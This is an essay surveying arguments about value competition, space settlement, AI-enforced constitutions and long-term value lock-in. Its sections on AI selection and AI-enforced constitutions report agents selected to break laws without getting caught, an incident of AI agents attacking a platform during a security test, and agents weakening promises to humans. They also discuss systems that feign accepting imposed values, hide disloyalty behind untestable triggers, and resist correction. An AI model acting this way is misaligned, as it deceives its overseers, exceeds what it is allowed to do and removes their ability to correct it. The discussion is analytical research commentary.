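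A unit of time could be a year or a century, depending on how quickly one expects values to spread. If the rates are instead growth factors per generation, like those of the Amish or the Haredim, the altruists peak at 28% in the twelfth generation but still lose in the end. Even without fanatics, altruists whose rate was only 10% above everyone else's would need more than 16 units of time to grow from 1% to 5%.

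Crawford doesn't expect any fanatical movement to keep the highest growth rate forever, and a group that grows steadily can overtake movements that each grow fastest only briefly. In another example, altruists start at 5% of the population with a steady growth rate of 1.5, and ten fanatical groups share the rest. Each fanatical group takes a turn at a rate of 2 while the other nine are at 0.8. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, but each one's average rate is only 0.92. After every group has had one turn, the altruists make up about 95% of the population.

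A group's size is also a poor measure of its influence. Altruists may gain allies because they are more willing to compromise, while fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence opponents. Crawford adds that people who worry about the distant future have good reasons to avoid drastic, irreversible action, since they know how badly it could go and how unsure they are of their own values. People with short-term goals may reshape institutions for their own benefit without that hesitation. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign probabilities to the outcome. That seems right, because the model's result depends almost entirely on growth rates that nobody can estimate a century ahead.

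### Assadi's three conditions

Anyone who plans to expand first and enjoy the results later also needs the competition to end. If settlers who stop expanding to build schools always lose their planets, no settler can safely stop. Assadi gives three conditions that might end the competition or make it harmless.

- **A world government** could ban practices that help their users compete but that hardly anyone wants. "World" here includes every place people have settled.
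- **Strong coordination** between independent powers could achieve the same thing by agreement.
- **A strong defensive advantage** would let each group ignore its competitors and live as it liked.

A world government could come about by agreement or by conquest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar leap could raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. The government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for only about a thousandth of the time Earth is likely to stay habitable.

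Groups can sometimes coordinate without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. They policed the system themselves. Rival powers in space might try to coordinate by jointly building robots that enforce a treaty, but each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them. A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard tampering could be to detect. Contestants had to write software for checking nuclear warheads under an imaginary disarmament treaty. The winner's code looked harmless, but it accepted objects containing very little nuclear material as real warheads, so a country could have pretended to disarm.

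Agreement would be easier if people came to want the same things, and Assadi considers several ways this might happen. Many political disputes may be about facts rather than values, and better evidence could settle them. There may also be moral truths that people eventually discover, or people with different values may converge if they reflect for long enough. The religious history of the Holy Roman Empire gives little reason to count on any of these soon.

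Assadi turns the three conditions into a formula for the lowest probability that someone should give to an evolutionary future, one that almost nobody would have chosen:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, if there is no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, if there is neither)

Suppose, for illustration, that these probabilities are 60%, 70% and 50%. The result is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%. Assadi's formula leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI systems first. If that chance is 20%, the result falls to 0.21 × 0.8, or about 17%. To get the original 21% below 1%, someone would have to give each condition nearly an 80% chance of holding even if the ones before it had failed. Assadi argues that people need a lot of confidence about the distant future to dismiss the possibility, but he does not defend any particular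 number.

The result is a minimum because a condition can hold without preventing an unwanted future. A world government, for example, might allow competition that it could have banned. But the result is a minimum only if competition is certain to produce an unwanted future whenever all three conditions fail. Shulman and Christiano give some reason to doubt this. If patient groups with different values all expand equally fast, competition might leave the original mix of values roughly unchanged.

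### Attack and defence between the stars

Distance has protected unusual ways of life before. For thousands of years, farmers could not reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, so the foragers there never had to compete with them. Assadi suggests that space settlers could compete hard for a while and then live as they pleased once nobody could reach them.

Conquering a planet around another star would be difficult. The invaders would have to carry everything they needed, slow down on arrival and fight defenders who had a whole planet's resources. They would also be acting on old information. If they travelled 10 light-years at half the speed of light, their latest information from before departure would be 30 years old when they arrived.

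Destroying a planet's cities would be much easier than taking them. A one-kilogram object moving at half the speed of light has as much energy as about 3.3 million tons of TNT, and it doesn't need to slow down. Defenders might also get little warning. A missile launched from 10 light-years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about five weeks after the light from its launch.

An attacker gains no land by wrecking a planet, so fear is a more likely motive than greed. Neighbours who see each other with a ten-year delay have trouble checking whether the other side is arming, and no court could make either keep a promise. The same problems of private information and commitment made peace difficult in the Thirty Years War.

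In an essay for Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres drew on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls his picture of a war of all against all largely flawed and warns that taking such arguments too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. Neither side can test its case, because the balance between attack and defence depends on weapons that nobody has invented.

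Even perfect defences would protect only what a group already had. The Racers could not take the Builders' planets, but they would still reach every empty star first. If the Builders held ten planets and the Racers ended up with ten billion, the Builders' values would survive but have little influence on the universe as a whole. A defensive advantage therefore preserves the most variety if it arrives after groups with different values have each claimed a large share of space.

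In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, making attacks between them impossible. But selection would operate until then, and settlers within each group could keep competing afterwards. Assadi, crediting Finnveden, also notes that the problem would arise again whenever civilisations from different planets met.

### Selection among AI agents

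Software minds could start competing long before anyone reaches another star. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems already meet the requirements for natural selection, because they differ from one another, new versions keep many features of old ones, and some versions spread more than others. They can also go through generations far faster than people can.

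In one of his examples, a company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it has more options, so on average it makes more money. Rivals then copy it. Deception and selfishness can spread among AI agents this way even if nobody wants them to, and one careful developer can't stop the process if others are less careful.

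Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks this kind of fear confuses software with living things. Animals want to survive and dominate because those that didn't want to left fewer descendants. People keep AI systems that are useful to them, which favours eagerness to please. A language model stops when its power supply fails, and takes no steps to restore it. Heylighen worries more that AI systems will flatter people and reinforce their delusions.

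He has a good argument against assuming that AI systems will share our hunger for power, but it doesn't fully answer Hendrycks. An agent, like the one that avoids getting caught, can be useful to its owner and harmful to everyone else. Such an agent will spread as long as its owner profits, whether or not it has any drive to survive.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a security test. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) points out that the agents used a message board to pass on techniques and even a mistaken belief about how the test was scored. The official reports don't suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves, so he compares the process to the spread of ideas rather than genes. The attack shows that behaviour no user asked for can spread from one agent to another, but it is not evidence that AI systems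 want to survive.

Chassang mainly asks whether AI agents could keep one another loyal to humans after humans had lost control. He set up a game with 100 farms, each run by an AI agent with a "constitution", a short list of written principles. Half of the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and a farm needs a partner of the other kind to make beer. Each agent decides whom to trade with and how much of its beer to give to humans, and invests the rest in expansion. Every round, 40 farms close and new ones replace them, with constitutions copied mostly from the farms that invested most. The agents also revise their constitutions during the game.

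Giving beer away slows a farm's growth, so selection works against generosity. Farms can counter this by refusing to trade with farms that don't share. But if everyone shares, a farm loses nothing by dropping that refusal, because nobody checks whether its partners still enforce it. Once enough farms have dropped it, selfish farms can find partners again and outgrow the rest. Chassang proposes a rule that also rejects any partner without the same rule. He proves that a population following this rule can resist a few selfish newcomers, who can trade only with one another.

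Strict enforcers do badly once they lose their large majority. Suppose they give half of their beer to humans, and a fraction u of all farms is selfish. An enforcer finds a willing partner with probability 1 − u and invests the other half of its beer, so its growth is proportional to (1 − u) ÷ 2. A selfish farm's growth is proportional to u. The two are equal when u is one third, so selfish farms take over once they make up more than a third of all farms. If rare mutations in both directions are equally common, a population of ten farms consists entirely of enforcers only about 0.2% of the time.

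Chassang therefore designed a "pragmatic" constitution that is less demanding when generosity becomes rare. Agents with this constitution give humans half their beer if their partner also shares and 30% otherwise. They apply their strictest trading rules only while farms are giving humans more than 40% on average. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 rounds each.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer that humans got | Beer that humans got | Total beer | Completed trades |
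|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Also reject partners who don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Also reject partners without the same rules | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The strict rule gave humans a larger share of the beer than the simpler refusal but hardly any more beer, because farms turned down so many trades. The pragmatic version did better on both share and amount, though with only ten runs its lead in amount is barely significant. Generosity declined under all four constitutions, and in the last 20 rounds humans got only about 6% of the beer under the first three. Agents weakened their promises to humans, or gradually replaced them with notes about which seeds grew best, but rarely became openly selfish. Some of the decline may therefore come from how they rewrote their principles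 rather than from selection.

Chassang assumes that agents can read one another's constitutions, and he acknowledges that it would be hard to check whether an agent follows its own. He also accepts that the method would fail if a few large producers didn't need partners. No farm in the game can make beer alone, but the same problem would arise in space, because a colony several light-years from its nearest neighbour would have to make almost everything itself and would lose very little if the others refused to trade with it.

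## Constitutions enforced by artificial intelligence

The founders of a distant colony could send it AI systems with the goal of upholding the founders' constitution and enough power to enforce it. This could give the founders a stronger hold over the colony than the threat of refusing to trade. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues argue that such institutions could keep a set of values in force for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

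Their claim is about what people could do and isn't a prediction. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It doesn't require AI that is smarter than people.

### Storing and enforcing the constitution

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill reduces the proposal to four steps. He imagines one country, company, alliance or world government that already dominates the world and wants its constitution to last.

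| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has its enforcement as a goal | Developers can give an AI system the goal they intend, which researchers call alignment |
| Let this AGI direct the police and the army | No outsider can defeat it, and no insider can take control of it |
| Store copies in many places | No disaster or attack destroys or alters most of the copies at once |
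| Reload the original to check the AI systems now doing the work | The original can still judge a changed world, and its checks can expose a disloyal system |

A written constitution leaves many questions open, as two centuries of argument about the American one show. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a human brain copied into software, or an AGI that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length. MacAskill compares reloading the original mind to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Jefferson would presumably have objected, since he wanted every law to expire after 19 years.

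Copying protects the stored mind from random damage. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks, and the institution always restores the version that most copies agree on. The chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. This works only if the copies fail independently, so they have to be far apart, and even distance may not stop a hacker. Finnveden and colleagues worry more about cybersecurity than about any other threat to an institution that already dominates the world.

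Human rulers depend on officials and soldiers who may refuse to obey, as Charles V found when he tried to restore Catholic worship. AI officials that shared the institution's goal would remove this problem and could also watch everyone else. In 2022, eight chips that together may do as much computing as a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, an AI guard watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. Computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade, so ten years later the guard might cost between about $290 and $14,600 a year.

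Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an institution would need to go this far. It could probably survive by stopping people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. It might even let the population change the constitution by voting.

The proposal works best if no outside power is strong enough to interfere. But MacAskill thinks single countries could do something similar at home, and two countries could sign a treaty that all their military AI systems enforced. If each could verify the other's systems, neither would have to trust the other's promises. However, such an agreement could stay in force after both sides had come to regret it, as MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

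### Whether the goals would stay the same

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure about alignment. Nobody has solved that problem, but they think a dominant institution would face an easier version of it, because it could make do with human-level AI, ban competing systems, and spend years on tests that would bankrupt an ordinary company. If developers fail to solve alignment, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge, rather than a return to normal human politics.

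Even a perfectly stored goal might change in use, because an AGI has to keep learning about the world. Suppose a constitution guarantees every person one vote, and a citizen later makes a million copies of her own mind. The original AGI can't decide how many votes she has until someone explains what copying a mind involves, and the explanation could bias the answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many fresh copies of the original AGI and giving each the facts in a different order. If their rulings depend on the order, something other than the constitution is affecting them. The institution could also repeatedly reset its working systems to a state it had already tested.

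A cautious enough institution could ban any subject that made its judges disagree, and could stop philosophy and then technology as well. Values that would not survive scrutiny might therefore last because nobody was allowed to examine them. This is one reason Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that values could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation willing to stagnate could avoid most of the experiences that change values. They add that repeatedly resetting and testing AI systems might be a moral catastrophe if those systems have interests.

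Tests can also miss a disloyal system. An AI system might behave well except when it receives an input that its testers can't produce, such as the two prime factors of an enormous number. The system could check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them could take longer than the testers have. The testers would then have to detect the disloyalty by reading the system's internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution willing to pay for the work could probably develop AI transparent enough for this, though they say they are very uncertain.

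*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a similar scheme, in which each AI system refuses to help build a successor unless the successor will keep the same promise. Steering one system reliably is already difficult, and steering a long line of them is presumably harder. If each handover had a 99.9% chance of preserving the promise, the promise would have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 handovers. Comparing every new system with the stored original would stop small changes from adding up unnoticed, but it wouldn't help if the test kept missing the same flaw. The scheme would probably also make an AI system's goals harder to correct, and many researchers consider the ability to correct them essential for preventing accidents.

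*Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that advanced systems would pretend to accept an imposed constitution while looking for ways around it, and would be more likely to keep values they shared with people, such as autonomy and creativity. But a system that really had the constitution as its goal would have no reason to evade it. The disagreement is therefore about whether training can give a system that goal or only make it appear to have it. Chassang's farming game gives some reason for concern because its agents gradually weakened their promises to humans, although the game invited them to revise their principles.

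Hanson makes a more mundane objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. Software can last indefinitely, but it "consistently rots". A program can stop being useful even if none of its bits change, because everything around it has changed. He also doubts that AGI will keep its values in a separate module that learning doesn't change. Finnveden and colleagues accept that it may not, so they rely heavily on resets and supervision. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they regard the arguments as fairly robust support for a probability of at least 20%.

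### Immortal rulers and designed citizens

MacAskill describes several other ways today's values could last, not all of which need a constitution. One is for the people in power to stop dying. He imagines Stalin copying his own mind into software in the 1950s, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Without such loyal staff, a ruler would gain less from a long life. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the far future, which found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Rivals and rebellions remove most dictators before old age does.

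Rulers could also design their successors. MacAskill thinks the citizens of a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, because someone would have built them to. The same thing could happen in a free society if parents and companies gave every new mind the moral views of the day. People who designed their children's values could keep nearly all of their children in the group, whereas even the Amish lose some of theirs to other ways of life. This might also stop young people from growing up to disagree with their parents, which is a common source of moral progress.

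People might even make their own values permanent. A religious believer could alter his mind so that no evidence would make him doubt, and his neighbours might then press others to prove their loyalty in the same way. Some preferences would be self-protecting, since someone who chose to want to obey a particular teacher, and to keep wanting to, would not want to undo the change.

Concentrated power would remove the rivals that have usually forced regimes to change. MacAskill worries about the character of anyone likely to become a world dictator, and adds that such a person would never have to listen to an opposing argument. A regime could start without a plan for eternity, using ten secure years to arrange another twenty, and those to arrange another forty. If the periods kept doubling, it would pass a million years in the seventeenth. But every period would have to go to plan, and if each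 had a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all seventeen did would be about 17%.

Overall, MacAskill thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, and the odds today are even. The variance would fall by a third if, by 2100, a well-informed observer put the odds at about 79 to 21 either way. MacAskill gives the figure as his own view, without a calculation, so it deserves less weight than an estimate from data.

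### Who would write it

If a constitution will last for a million years, it matters a great deal who writes it. Suppose two groups are about to divide 100 planets and 100 stars. The Gardeners mostly want planets to live on. The Simulators mostly want stars, whose energy would power minds that run as software. Each planet is worth 0.8 to the Gardeners and each star 0.2, while the Simulators value them the other way round, so owning everything is worth 100 to either group. The Gardeners have 60% of the population and a 60% chance of winning a war.

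| How they decide | Value to the Gardeners | Value to the Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on who gets everything | 100 | 0 |
| War, winner takes everything | 60 on average | 40 on average |
| Gardeners take the planets, Simulators take the stars | 80 | 80 |

Both groups are better off with the bargain than with war, even though the war in this example destroys nothing, because the bargain gives each resource to the people who want it most. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, uses a similar trade of planets for stars to argue that groups racing to control the first AGI should agree to share the results.

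Tomasik expects any such agreement to reflect each side's chance of winning, because nobody will accept less than they could expect from a fight. If the Gardeners had an 85% chance of victory, the planets alone would no longer satisfy them. They might also hold out for 40 of the stars, which would give them 88 and leave the Simulators with 48, still far more than the 15 they could expect from fighting. Tomasik doesn't claim this is fair. He thinks people may wish everyone had an equal say, but the powerful have no reason to agree to that.

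A bargain among the powerful can also come at the expense of everyone else, as the British compromise of 1833 on slavery did.

The table also shows why a secure majority might refuse to bargain. The Gardeners get 80 from trade, which is better than a gamble worth 60 but worse than the 100 they get from a vote. A minority does well out of bargaining only if the majority can't take everything or hardly wants what the minority is asking for.

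Some groups would rather gamble on getting everything than accept a share. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. If there were 100 units of matter, half of it would be worth 2,500 to this person, while an even chance of getting all of it would be worth 5,000 on average. He thinks such people are rare. Disputes over sacred values are more common, and offers of money can make people less willing to give way on them. People may still trade one sacred value for another, as the Catholic and Lutheran estates arguably did when they took turns ruling Osnabrück.

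Tomasik would settle these questions before anyone leaves for other galaxies. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, is 110 million light-years across. If its inhabitants held a congress at the centre, delegates from the edge would need 55 million years to send their views and another 55 million to hear the decision. It would be easier to assign each group its own region at the start, or to have every ship carry the same compromise. But he doubts that complex AI systems could keep their goals for billions of years. If he is right, civilizations in distant galaxies might develop different values and eventually come into conflict, despite their ancestors' agreement.

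### Cheap concessions, bans and threats

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about minorities. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar society, while a small group wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the whole Milky Way, and the small group could have all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine. The majority would give up almost nothing it cared about, so the minority could probably get those galaxies in exchange for little.

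Groups could sometimes also share the same resources. If some people value only bliss and others only wisdom, they might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. AI systems could make these deals much easier by finding trades that nobody had noticed and enforcing contracts that neither side could break.

Two groups gain less from trade if both want as much as possible of the same thing. People who worship rival gods have little to offer each other, since neither side values the other's temples. Moorhouse and MacAskill think either of them would gain more from trading with an environmentalist. They also expect enormously rich people to have satisfied their ordinary wants and to spend most of what is left on goals with no natural limit, such as owning more galaxies than a rival. A minority might therefore get better terms by bargaining early, while most people would still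 settle for a comfortable life.

Majority rule could destroy these gains with almost no benefit to the majority. The Gardeners might each feel only a mild distaste for simulated minds, yet they might vote to ban them everywhere, including in galaxies that no Gardener will ever visit. An AI-enforced constitution would then make the ban permanent, whereas at Speyer the Catholic majority could change its mind and the Lutherans could resist.

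Threats could do even more damage. Both sides of a trade prefer it to having no contact, but an extortionist threatens to do something the other side hates unless that side gives in. Suppose the Gardeners and Simulators have made their bargain, and each values the outcome at 80. The Simulators then threaten to use a single star to create suffering that the Gardeners would count as a loss of 30. If the Gardeners believe the threat, they should be willing to give up as much as 30 to prevent it. Whether they give up the full 30 or the Simulators carry out the threat, the Gardeners end up with 50, less than they could have expected from a war.

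The AI systems that make promises reliable would also make threats reliable. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people who care about others may be the easiest to extort and the least willing to threaten anyone in return. If suffering matters more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce, then carrying out threats with even a small share of future resources could outweigh most of the good done with the rest. A law against threats might help, but they aren't sure every group would accept one. They say they haven't studied the problem closely. Researchers have published little about it, partly for fear of inspiring threats.

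### Goods that everyone values and nobody funds

Another kind of bargain could work even when everybody's wants are unlimited. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everybody values a little. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations.

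If people act separately, they all make copies of themselves, and each gets a value of 1,000. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a value of 1 from every galaxy, or 1,000,000 in total. Everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards, without becoming less selfish.

But each person would do slightly better by cheating. Someone who made copies while everyone else kept the agreement would get 999,999 from the others and 1,000 from the copies, for a total of 1,000,999. Economists call this free-riding. It also emptied the shared pools in Hauser and Rand's experiment until everyone had to follow the result of a vote.

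Forethought also models a world of 10 billion people with $100 trillion to spend. People first buy basic goods for themselves, then choose between luxuries that only they value and goods that everyone values. Each person values a dollar of their own luxuries 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared goods.

| Who controls the money | Basic goods | Private luxuries | Shared goods |
|---|---|---|---|
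| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone equally, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone equally, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination changes the result because each dollar a person gives up then brings 10 billion dollars of shared goods, which they value twice as much as the luxury that dollar would have bought. A dictator has nobody to make this deal with. The model therefore supports spreading power widely while keeping some way to make everyone pay.

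Voluntary contracts may not be enough to fund public goods. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, one holdout can block it. If it needs only 90% of people, each can hope to be in the other 10%. Where people can edit their own minds, someone might even make themselves stop caring about a public good to avoid paying for it. Forethought therefore prefers elected governments that can tax people, as countries already do to pay for most public goods.

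The argument depends heavily on what future people want. Many people today give a roughly fixed share of their income to good causes regardless of how much good each dollar does, and such people wouldn't give more if others matched their gifts. A dictator could be more generous than a crowd. Suppose there are 100 units of wealth and everyone insists on keeping one unit before giving any away. One owner would leave 99 units for shared goods, while fifty equal owners would leave 50. The shared goods might also be bad ones, as in Forethought's example of people who agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly.

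### Permanent mistakes and permanent competition

A fair process can produce a bad constitution if nearly everyone is wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asks what would have happened if developers had trained powerful AI systems in the 1960s, when many people saw nothing wrong with prejudices that now seem appalling. In 1958 Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. If Americans had approved a constitution in a free vote in 1958 and given it to AI systems to enforce, it might still ban those marriages today.

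AI systems could hold values in place without enforcing anything. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model societies whose members use AI often, and highlight the risk of lock-in when the AI doesn't adapt as norms change. To illustrate one way this could happen with invented numbers, suppose support for a reform starts at 20 on a scale of 100, and public debate raises it by 10 points in each generation. After each debate, people consult AI advisers whose view stays at 20, and end up halfway between that view and their own. Support rises to 25, then 27.5, and never gets past 30. If developers updated the advisers to match public opinion after each debate, support would reach 100 in the eighth generation.

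The remaining moral mistakes may be harder to correct than earlier ones. Enslaved people could revolt and women could organise for the vote, but Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that chickens can't go on strike. Designers could also build digital workers that never complain. For such reasons, MacAskill told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in February 2026 that people shouldn't try to lock in their best guess about the ideal society. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a constitution that protects a few ways of changing it, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, and resists all other changes. Someone would still have to decide who counts as a voter and what counts as reflection.

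In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill hopes for a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which people are safe from disaster and can work out what they value before they settle the stars. He would also consider international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson thinks this would increase the danger of values being frozen, because a central power strong enough to limit competition between countries could also freeze their values. Competition might eventually lead everyone to similar values too, but he expects a central regulator to do so much faster. He suspects many people favour regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose the competition.

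Hanson is right that a power able to prevent lock-in would also be able to cause it. But competition also does harm, as the shorter and sicker bodies of the first farmers show, and it doesn't favor the values people would choose after thinking about them. His argument supports keeping several independent powers more than it supports letting them compete without limits. Moorhouse and MacAskill would agree with part of this, because they think a world run by a few people is less likely to include anyone with the right moral views.

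Hanson also doubts that any single power will take over. He thinks MacAskill's case depends on one AI system improving so quickly that it leaves the rest of the world behind, which he has long considered unlikely. He argues that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would meet alien rivals in roughly a billion years, so lock-in could never be permanent.

Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely thing to upset an otherwise stable civilisation. But a billion years is about 200,000 times as long as written history. If territory in space is easy to defend, the aliens might not be able to change anything when they arrived.
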